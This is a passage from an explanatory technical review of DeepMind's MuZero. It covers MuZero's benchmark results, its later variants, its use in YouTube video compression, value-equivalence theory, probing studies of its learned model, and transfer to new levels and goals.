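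The board encodings reflect some knowledge of the rules. For example, DeepMind gave MuZero a longer history in chess because of how draws work in that game. The Atari input was closer to raw experience, since it was only pixels and past actions. MuZero also had a great deal of practice. In board games, DeepMind used 1,000 of its specialised chips to generate games and only 16 to train the network. As with AlphaZero, it trained a separate network for every game, 60 in all.

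### The 2019 results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it did less computation for each position in the search tree. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move. Since AlphaZero searched with the real rules, these results are good evidence that MuZero's learned model was accurate enough for expert play.

Researchers score Atari agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. After 20 billion frames of training per game, MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%. The previous best agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921% after 37.5 billion frames, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. With only 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze had a median of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best earlier model-free agent trained on that many frames.

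The median does not show that MuZero did worse than the human tester in six games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where the tester scored 6,464. In both games a player has to do a lot before earning any points. MuZero's model learns what matters only from rewards and from values based on them, so an agent that almost never finds a reward has very little to learn from, however well it can plan.

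Results also varied between runs of the same game. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero ten times on Q*bert, its scores averaged about 237,000, with a standard deviation of 193,000. Its score in their main comparison was 72,276. The overall median is more reliable than any one of these numbers.

### How much does planning help?

In one experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a MuZero network trained to play Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move and gave it up to 50 seconds. Its rating rose by more than 1,000 Elo points. (A player with a 1,000-point lead should win more than 99% of games.) AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, improved by almost the same amount. The learned model therefore stayed useful in searches far larger than any in its training.

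Extra search helped much less in Atari. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following f's initial prediction. By the end of training, f had apparently learned most of what could be gained from search.

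Planning still helped during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all with 50. Networks trained with more simulations learned faster and reached higher scores. MuZero learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions.

The researchers also replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version matched R2D2's final score in Ms. Pac-Man, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a far lower score. This result supports training with search, though it comes from only one game. The experiments suggest that a model can help by improving decisions when the agent acts, as in Go, or mainly by producing better training targets, as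 in Atari. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that the finished agent plans far ahead.

### Later versions

The original MuZero considers every possible action, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Even a body with only 21 controls and three settings for each has about 10 billion possible actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from its policy and searches only those. The draw already favours actions that the policy rates as likely, so the search gives the sampled actions roughly equal values of P to avoid counting the same preference twice. In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 possible moves worked nearly as well as the full search. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 controls, using less than a tenth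 of the experience earlier methods needed. On a benchmark that adds problems such as delays and noise to simulated robots, it scored 289 on the easy version of a humanoid task, well ahead of other methods, but only 1.19 on the hard version, where every method failed.

Another limitation is that g predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent a roll of the dice. Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), splits each step in two. It first predicts an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls, and then the probabilities of several chance outcomes. During training, another network assigns what happened next to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is. In backgammon the model came to use 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two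 dice, and in Go it used only one. Stochastic MuZero beat a strong backgammon program, GNUbg Grandmaster, with a much smaller search. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it outperformed the best earlier programs, which had been given a simulator of the game.

Gumbel MuZero, introduced by Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, changes the search so that it works with very few simulations. Suppose three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and f gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following f, by choosing at random according to these probabilities, would yield 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most likely actions would miss the good one and yield 0. Gumbel MuZero instead samples different actions at random according to f's probabilities, so a sample of two would include the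 good action about 49% of the time. Danihelka and colleagues proved that their way of choosing among the sampled actions does at least as well on average as following f, provided that the search evaluates the actions correctly. On a small 9-by-9 Go board, the earlier MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2.

EfficientZero, a 2021 variant, learns from far less play. It adds a loss term that compares the latent state predicted by g with the one h computes from the actual next observation. This lets the model learn from every step, even those with no reward. After about two hours of play per game, a five-hundredth of what MuZero Reanalyze used, its mean score over 26 Atari games was nearly twice the human level. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, combined this approach with sampled actions and a Gumbel search, and extended it to simulated robots.

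### Compressing video for YouTube

MuZero's one documented industrial use is in video compression. A program called a codec shrinks a video before it is sent over the internet, deciding how much detail to discard from each frame. The video has a size limit, so using too many bits on a quiet opening leaves too few for a busy ending. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a game in which each move sets the compression level of the next frame, from 0 to 255. Since there is no opponent, the agent competes with its own past results on the same video. It wins if it improves the picture quality without exceeding the size limit, or if it exceeds the limit by less than before.

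Mandhane and colleagues trained the agent on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 clips from a separate collection. At equal picture quality, measured by how closely the pixels match the original, its files were on average 4.72% smaller than those of the codec's usual method. A slightly modified reward increased the saving to 6.28%. When quality was measured with VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The agent exceeded the size limit in 20% of test cases, compared with 64% for the usual method. In one clip, it saved bits during the first 140 frames for a change of scene near the end. Its input gave some indication of the change because it included statistics about every frame in the video.

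DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% after YouTube began using the agent on part of its live traffic. The agent's learning carried over to videos it had never seen, but the task stayed the same. The system also differed from the original MuZero in two ways. Mandhane and colleagues found it crucial to train the network to predict additional measurements of the encoding, so predicting policies and values alone was not enough for the model to learn how the codec behaved. To save time, they also tested the agent without search, so it planned during training but followed only its policy network in the tests.

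Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the result was "one tiny step into the real world". Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the company had since extended MuZero to decisions about how the codec groups frames. It also reports that a trial using AlphaZero rather than MuZero reduced the share of underused hardware in Google's data centres by up to 19%.

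## What does MuZero's model represent?

MuZero's training never required its latent states to match the real screen or board. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The invented rules could be close to the real ones, or they could work only for the agent's current goal and way of playing. We need experiments on trained agents to find out what MuZero's model contains, because we can work out mathematically only what a model has to get right for planning to succeed.

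### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of the kind of model that MuZero learns. It starts from one step of the Bellman equation. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update for state s is the expected next reward plus the discounted number of the next state:

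T(π, v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses, S′ is the state that follows, and E stands for the average over chance. The same calculation with a learned model in place of the real environment gives T̃(π, v). The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if

T̃(π, v) = T(π, v) for every π in Π and every v in F.

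A planner that considers only those policies and scores states only with those functions gets the same results from the model as from the real environment.

Larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer models that qualify. Suppose a world has 10 states and 4 actions, and the rewards are known. A model of it needs 400 transition probabilities (10 × 4 × 10), and each pairing of a policy with a function gives 10 equations, one per state. Four suitable policies and one function give 40 equations, which many models can satisfy. With ten independent functions, the same four policies give 400 equations, which leave only the true model.

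Grimm and colleagues argue that a small network should use its limited capacity to represent what planning requires. They tested this on a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Models fitted to value equivalence generally led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially when model capacity was restricted.

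In a sequel, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped the arbitrary functions. Let V(π, s) be the true value of state s under policy π, and Ṽ(π, s) the value that the model implies if the agent follows π inside it forever. The model is properly value equivalent with respect to Π if

Ṽ(π, s) = V(π, s) for every π in Π and every state s.

So each policy in the set Π must earn as much reward, on average, in the model as in the real environment. Many wrong models can meet this condition even if Π contains every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues found one for the four-room maze in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow. The model's errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the correct value.

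Such a model is good enough for perfect planning if it gives correct values for all deterministic policies, the ones that always take the same action in the same state. At least one deterministic policy is optimal, and the model ranks them all correctly, so a policy that is best in the model is also best in reality. But leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner will choose a worse one.

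### A model that merges two rooms

Suppose an agent in a start room can go left to a red room or right to a blue room. Moving gives no reward, but each coloured room gives a reward of 1 on the next step, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, both actions have a value of 0.9. A properly value-equivalent model could leave out the difference between the two rooms, using the same latent state for both, and still predict every reward and value correctly.

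If only the blue room now gives a reward, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 0.9. The merged model must give both actions the same value, because in the model both lead to the same latent state. If researchers refitted its reward prediction to equal amounts of data from the two rooms, it would predict the average reward of 0.5, and so a value of 0.45 for each action. No amount of planning with this model could show that the agent should go right. A model that predicted the colour of the next room would only have to learn which colour is now rewarded, while the merged model would have to relearn where the agent's actions lead.

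Value equivalence permits this loss of information but doesn't require it. A real network might still distinguish the colours by chance, so finding out what it represents takes tests on new goals as well as definitions. An agent that had to pursue many goals could merge fewer rooms, and some theorems discussed later build on this idea.

### What a low training loss guarantees

MuZero doesn't train on every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that, for a simplified version of its loss and under a mild assumption about value errors, a low loss guarantees a small value error for the agent's current policy. A well-trained model should therefore accurately predict how well the agent will do if it keeps following that policy. Planning also requires accurate predictions for other policies, because a planner compares them with the current one.

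MuZero gets some experience of alternatives because it explores and its stored games include play by older versions of itself. Grimm and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this variety might explain why MuZero outperformed earlier value-equivalent agents. They later added a loss term that trained the model to predict the values of the agent's past policies too. After 500 million frames of training, this slightly raised the median score over 57 Atari games, which suggests that the standard loss leaves something out.

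Random events cause another problem. Suppose a coin flip leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. If a model simulates the coin correctly, its result will differ from the real flip half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. A loss like MuZero's would therefore favour the second model, although the first describes the coin correctly. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that such losses can lead to the wrong model and the wrong values when the model is random. The original MuZero avoids this problem because g is deterministic, and the same paper proves that a deterministic model can give correct values one step ahead in a random world. But the latent state such a model predicts after the coin flip has a value of 0.5, which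 neither real outcome has.

### How accurate is the model on unfamiliar actions?

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole, 30 in a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. For situations from the agents' own play, they compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

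The models' predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons for actions the agent would choose itself. But the error grew with each step, even within the 5 or 10 steps that MuZero was trained to predict. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that generated their data.

The researchers next tested the model on every possible sequence of actions, eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

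They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the errors were large. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better way to play if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

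The last experiment tested planning. MuZero's value network normally scores the situations that the search reaches. He et al. replaced these scores with the rewards from random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. They then compared searches guided by the learned policy with "free" searches that gave every action the same initial probability.

| | Free search with the learned model | Guided search with the learned model |
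|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy alone, but with limited gains |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, but with limited gains |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

Free search worked with the true model, so the failures in Lunar Lander and Breakout came from errors in what MuZero had learned. But the agents were fairly small. Those for Cart Pole used latent states of only eight numbers and trained in about three hours on eight processors.

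### How the policy keeps the search on familiar ground

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its policy steers the search away from unfamiliar actions. In its scoring rule, an action's exploration bonus is proportional to P, the probability the policy gives that action. Suppose a search has run 49 simulations from the current situation without trying an action. If P is 0.01, the bonus is 1.25 × 0.01 × √49, or about 0.09, and the search won't try the action while others score higher. If four actions had equal probability instead, P would be 0.25 and the bonus about 2.2. Since Q, an action's estimated value, can't exceed 1, the search would have tried the action long before.

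The model also tends to predict well for actions to which the policy gives a high probability (P). MuZero's searches choose the moves in its training games, so the model is trained mostly on moves that those searches favoured, and the policy learns to imitate the same searches. Jinke He and colleagues tested this in Cart Pole and found that searches guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than searches without that guidance.

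AlphaZero also uses its policy to guide its search, but it searches with the real rules. If it explores a strange move, it wastes some time. If MuZero does the same, its learned model might also make a false prediction that makes the move look good.

### What planning contributes

Errors in the model matter less if MuZero gains little from planning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this gain on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. They switched full tree search on and off at different stages. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the complete MuZero.

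| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it supplied better targets for the policy and took the agent into more useful situations to learn from. At test time it was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

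Limiting the depth of the search tree also made little difference in most tasks, and even in Go and Sokoban a limit of two steps gave reasonable results. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning. Doing well in them is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an accurate model of the distant future.

They also let trained agents plan with the real simulator instead of the learned model. This typically raised scores by only about two percentage points across the tasks they tested. In Ms. Pac-Man, scores more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

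A better model may not help, because the value network can also be wrong. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly, performance collapsed even with the real simulator. They attribute this to the value network being unreliable in situations that only unlikely actions lead to. The study by He and colleagues left the value network out of its planning tests, so value errors can't explain the failures it found. Together, the two studies suggest that both the model and the value network are less reliable when the search moves away from the agent's usual behaviour.

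### Looking at the latent states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained agents small enough that their latent states could be plotted. One task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. The car's position and velocity fully describe its situation. MuZero's latent states reproduced much of this two-dimensional layout, although nothing in its training required this.

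MuZero's learned representations also distorted the layout of positions and velocities in a useful way. A car just fast enough to reach the top and one slightly slower can have almost the same position and velocity, but the slower car will roll back and need another run-up. MuZero tended to place such states far apart. It grouped states by how easily the car could get from one to another, which in this task also means grouping states of similar value.

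De Vries and colleagues then traced the same drive through latent space in two ways. They either applied h to each new observation, or applied it once at the start and used g to predict every later latent state. The two paths should describe the same drive, but they often ran through completely different regions. f can still learn to predict correct values in both regions, but what it learns from the states that h produces may not help it with those that g predicts.

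A loss term that pulled the two paths together sped up learning in Mountain Car but not in Cart Pole. The researchers suggest that it helps most when rewards are rare, as in Mountain Car, and the agent has little else to learn from. EfficientZero adds a loss term that works similarly.

The agents could also drive "blindfolded", using g to update the latent state between occasional observations of the car. All of them still solved Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps. One agent trained with the extra loss term solved it with one every 200, although training had covered predictions only three steps ahead. Each result comes from a single run, but the results illustrate that small errors in a model needn't change which action looks best.

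To inspect MuZero's latent states in another way, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture, together with MuZero in five games. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for current positions and stayed recognisable over several imagined moves, but were blurry by about 20. In Breakout, the ball was sometimes missing even from the decoded picture of the current frame, and in Ms. Pac-Man the ghosts were blurred. Beyond the five prediction steps used in training, the Atari pictures deteriorated much faster than the boards.

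Training with a decoder encourages the network to keep visual detail, so these pictures may overstate what an ordinary MuZero represents. In the researchers' own tests on Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a low weight and much better when the weight was high, but the agent's scores showed no clear trend. An agent can apparently play equally well whether or not its latent states allow an accurate picture of the game.

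Illegal moves also produced blurry boards. In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. The model was not trained on such positions and had not learned that the game was over, but its value estimates still reflected who had won, staying close to the real result for about ten moves beyond the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues also found a reason search can tolerate a faulty model. Suppose four imagined positions all have a true value of 0.5, and MuZero estimates 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Each estimate is wrong, but they average 0.5. Tree search relies on such averages, and in Go, averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps greatly reduced the error. In Pong, averaging didn't help because the errors tended to go in the same direction, though the errors stayed within a limited range.

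The effect of longer searches fits this pattern. Adding simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once searches reached thousands of simulations.

### Recent probes of other world models

Researchers can also study a latent state by training a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict a known quantity from it, such as a ball's position. The October 2026 paper *Understanding the limits of latent world models* cites probing studies of AlphaZero, the early Atari agent DQN, later model-free agents and recurrent world models. Recent work on other systems helps show which of MuZero's features come from its training objective.

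Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two models trained to predict what will appear on the screen. In Breakout and Pong, linear probes could read the score and the positions of objects from the models' internal states. Shifting the internal state in the direction a probe had identified changed the model's predictions to match, which is evidence that the model uses this information. Tracking the ball directly helps a model predict the screen, which MuZero is not trained to do.

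Information that a probe can read may still be of little use for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four models on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Probes recovered the state of the world almost equally well from all four, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots that learns its values with a loss from the same family as MuZero's. Five released versions of different sizes all predicted rewards well for a running cheetah. They differed much more in how well they predicted the effects of actions on the cheetah's movement, and the versions with larger errors tended to run worse. The largest version had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest movement error and a very poor running score, so accurate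 reward predictions don't guarantee that the rest of the model is accurate.

Training on observations doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the same study, a model trained on video without rewards had less than half of TD-MPC2's error on the cheetah's movement. But in a stricter test of predicting how a change of action would alter the cheetah's speed five steps later, the video-trained model did worse than assuming no effect. These results cover one task and a handful of models with different kinds of input, so they don't show which training method is better in general.

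### A model of the game or a richer network?

He et al. suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by improving the agent's value and policy networks. Each use of the dynamics function g adds more computation before the prediction function f produces its estimates, much as extra layers would. Learning to predict several steps ahead also affects which features the representation function h extracts from the screen. On this reading, the model is largely a way of building and training a more powerful network, and its predicted futures don't need to be accurate.

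The evidence from Atari fits this reading fairly well. Deep search adds little at test time, very long searches can hurt performance, and the latent states need not allow the screen to be reconstructed accurately. But Hamrick and colleagues' results show that search improves training by comparing actions and steering the agent towards useful experience, which requires the model to predict at least the near future correctly.

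Go is much harder to explain in this way. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero far longer searches in Go, its play improved almost as much as AlphaZero's did with longer searches. The network stayed the same, so the improvement came from searching more continuations, which would hardly have worked if the model had been badly wrong about where moves lead.

This is consistent with the failures of free search, because MuZero's policy and value network guided the long searches in Go. He and colleagues didn't test Go, and their agents had far less training than DeepMind's, so a free search with DeepMind's Go network might do better than theirs did. Most plausibly, MuZero learned a good model of Go for the moves a strong player would consider. There is little evidence that it can work out the position after a terrible move as easily as after a good one, as someone who knows the rules can.

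## Does what a world model learns carry over to new levels, goals and games?

MuZero's model is most accurate for the situations and actions it has met often in its own play. A new level of the same game differs slightly from that experience, and a new game differs much more. Researchers can transfer the algorithm, the trained weights of the whole agent, or only the world model, with a new policy trained on top of it.

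### New levels

Anand and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. After 30 million frames, they tested the agents on new levels without further training. They scaled the results so that 0 and 1 stand for a low and a high reference score in each game, though agents can score outside this range.

To separate the effects of MuZero's parts, they began with a model-free control that used Q-learning and the same network architecture. They then trained the control to predict rewards and values over five imagined steps, but did not let it use these predictions to choose actions. MuZero itself adds tree search. Finally, they gave MuZero one of three extra losses, which learn from the observations as well as the rewards:

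- Image reconstruction trains the network to redraw the screen from its latent states.
- Contrastive learning trains it to tell the frame that really followed from unrelated frames.
- Self-prediction compares predicted latent states with those computed from later frames, much as EfficientZero does.

| Agent | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free control | 0.51 | 0.36 |
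| Control with a learned model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Learning a model raised the control's score on new levels from 0.36 to 0.45, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to MuZero, even though the control never planned with the model. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that a model helps largely by giving the agent a better network, and this result fits that view. Adding self-prediction to MuZero raised its score by 0.14, as much as the gap between the original control and MuZero. The best earlier method, built specifically for new levels, scored 0.485 after 200 million frames.

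Anand and colleagues also trained decoders to redraw the screen from MuZero's latent states. In the game Chaser, the states kept the exact position of the player's character only for the current frame, but with the reconstruction loss they kept it for several imagined steps. Anand and colleagues concluded that in varied games, even the dynamics that matter for the task may be hard to learn from rewards alone. But the extra detail did not always help. Reconstruction left MuZero's score on new Chaser levels at 0.24, while self-prediction raised it to 0.89.

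Results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In Jumper, MuZero scored 0.75 on training levels and 0.32 on new ones, and self-prediction raised the score on new levels to 0.73. In Dodgeball, self-prediction lowered the score on new levels from 0.77 to 0.41. In Fruitbot, the model-free control scored 0.69 and MuZero scored 0.31. No version learned to solve new levels of Maze, where MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on new ones.

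The number of training levels mattered even more than the choice of loss:

| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | MuZero with self-prediction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

MuZero's training score and amount of play were almost the same in every row. After mastering ten levels, the agent had learned hardly anything that worked on new ones, and a better loss did not make up for training on so few levels. With unlimited levels, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels nearly closes, because the agent keeps meeting new levels during training too. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs, so the small differences between losses in those rows may be due to chance, but the overall trend is too large to be explained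 that way.

### New goals

To test new goals, Anand and colleagues used two of Meta-World's robot-arm benchmarks, ML-10 and ML-45, which have 10 and 45 training tasks. Both test the agent on tasks outside the training set. The agents saw camera images and their recent rewards, which rose as the arm came closer to succeeding, and had to infer the task from these. The researchers measured success on the test tasks with no further training, then trained the agents on those tasks for 10 million frames.

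| Benchmark and agent | Success on training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML-10, model-free control | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-45, MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| ML-45, model-free control | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

Without further training, MuZero did better than the control but still failed most of the time. With fine-tuning, pretrained agents learned the tasks faster than agents starting from scratch, which Anand and colleagues describe as weak positive transfer. The high success rates after fine-tuning do not alone show transfer, because an agent can also learn these tasks from scratch.

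The lower zero-shot result on ML-45 doesn't show that a wider range of tasks is useless, because the ML-45 agent had less training on each task. Both agents trained for 50 million frames, which is about 1.1 million per task for ML-45 and 5 million for ML-10. The ML-45 agent had also learned its training tasks less well.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer:

- **Biased data.** The model learned from play aimed at the training tasks, so it may be wrong about actions that only the new tasks require.
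- **Lost information.** Rewards shape the model, so it may leave out features that did not matter in the training tasks. This is the known risk of value equivalence.
- **An unknown goal.** The agent has to discover what earns reward, even if it already knows how the arm and the objects behave.
- **Short memory.** The agent sees only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to identify the task.

Their results are most relevant to the lost-information explanation. Image reconstruction trains the network to keep everything on the screen, so it should have helped if lost information were the main cause. But zero-shot success hardly changed with it, at 25.0% on ML-10 and 18.5% on ML-45, and self-prediction lowered the ML-10 figure to 17.8%. The evidence is not conclusive, because rewards were also shaping the network.

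The experiments can't separate the other explanations. Researchers would have to tell the agent the goal to test for an unknown goal, and change how the agent gathers experience to test for biased data, and later studies did both.

### Exploring without a goal

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first let their agent, MuZero with self-prediction, explore an environment without task rewards. Its only reward came from curiosity. The agent tried to predict the output of a fixed random network for each observation, and it received a larger reward when its error was larger. Errors shrink as observations become familiar, so the agent received more reward for finding something new. The researchers then removed the curiosity reward and fine-tuned the agent on ordinary tasks.

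In one environment, a two-dimensional survival game called Crafter, the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off threats. The game generates a new world for each episode and has 22 achievements. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then had one million steps with task rewards. The researchers compared all four combinations of MuZero and a model-free agent for the two phases:

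| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None (from scratch) | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The Crafter score is exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1, where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. It gives most credit for progress on rare achievements. Raising one success rate from 1% to 11% multiplies 1 + sᵢ by six, while raising another from 89% to 99% multiplies it by only 1.11. The score also counts every episode of fine-tuning, so it favours an agent that starts well. This is why the ranking by final reward is different. The agent that used MuZero in both phases came first on both measures, and it also beat DreamerV3, which scored 14.5 without an exploration phase. The comparison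 doesn't count the 150 million earlier steps, so it shows that the knowledge was useful, but not that this method needs fewer steps in total to learn Crafter.

Walker and colleagues then reset different parts of the network before fine-tuning. The dynamics model and the policy that guides the search, both learned during exploration, contributed most to transfer to new goals. Removing the pretrained reward and value predictions made no apparent difference, which is unsurprising because the agent had learned them for a curiosity reward that no longer existed.

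The benefit shrank when the environment changed. In RoboDesk, where a simulated arm faced the same objects in both phases, pretraining sped up learning but did not raise the final success rate. In Meta-World's ML-10, the test tasks included objects the agent had not seen while exploring. Pretraining gave MuZero only a small advantage over training from scratch, and only for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Model-free exploration made later learning worse. Walker and colleagues suspect that the agent could reuse only its knowledge of how the arm moves, and that this was not enough.

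This also complicates the earlier Meta-World result. Anand and colleagues treated ML-10 and ML-45 as tests of new goals with unchanged dynamics, but if the objects also change, a failure may have little to do with the goal. *RoleWorld* (2026) addresses changed objects with a model that represents an object's role separately from the object itself. For example, an agent that had already learned what food does would only have to find out which objects are now edible. *RoleWorld* reports robust generalisation on MARS, a benchmark in which objects behave very differently across environments.

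### Familiar parts in new combinations

A better test of new goals would keep the objects and physics the same and give the goal to the planner. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from four common world-model environments. In one, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the new version, Avoid-T, the agent has to move around without touching the block. Every position and action in the new task falls within the range of the training data, but many combinations of them are rare in that data.

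The world models learned from recordings of an expert doing the original task. Such recordings allow a model to take a shortcut. When the expert is far from the block, it almost always moves towards it. Suppose it does so 98% of the time. A model that ignored the chosen action and always predicted movement towards the block would be right 98% of the time. In general, a model can fit the recordings well by predicting

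T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that the expert chooses a. The result is what usually happens next when the expert is in control. It does not depend on the action that a planner wants to try, so it is useless for comparing actions.

Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by changing the action and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Predictions changed less in regions where the expert had behaved predictably, as one would expect if the models had partly learned the expert's habits. However, a small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

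The study tested five models that learn from images and three that received the true positions of everything in the scene. With the true positions, planning worked as well as before, or better, when the new goal only required free movement. It consistently got worse when the agent had to touch or manipulate an object, and the prediction error often rose tenfold to a thousandfold. Since these models received the true state and the planner was given the goal, neither poor vision nor an unknown goal can explain the worse results. The failures suggest that biased training data was the cause, at least for models trained on expert recordings. The study did not include MuZero, which explores during training, so its training data should include more varied actions.

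In an environment with two rooms and no objects, the models that learned from images became more accurate in their predictions on the new goal but reached it less often. The models with true positions did not have this problem. Apparently, a latent state can be easy to predict and still distort the distances or effects that a planner relies on.

Another way to prepare for new goals is to control which information the reward depends on. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) designed a model whose latent state includes symbols with known meanings, and only these symbols determine the reward. If the symbols included the positions of a key and a door, a designer could replace a reward for reaching the door with one for reaching the key, and the agent could adapt without acting in the environment again. But the new reward has to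 be a function of the same symbols, so the designer has to anticipate what future tasks will be about.

### From one Atari game to another

In a new game, the images, the effects of actions and the goal can all change at once. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether learning some Atari games could speed up learning another. Its method, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from little play.

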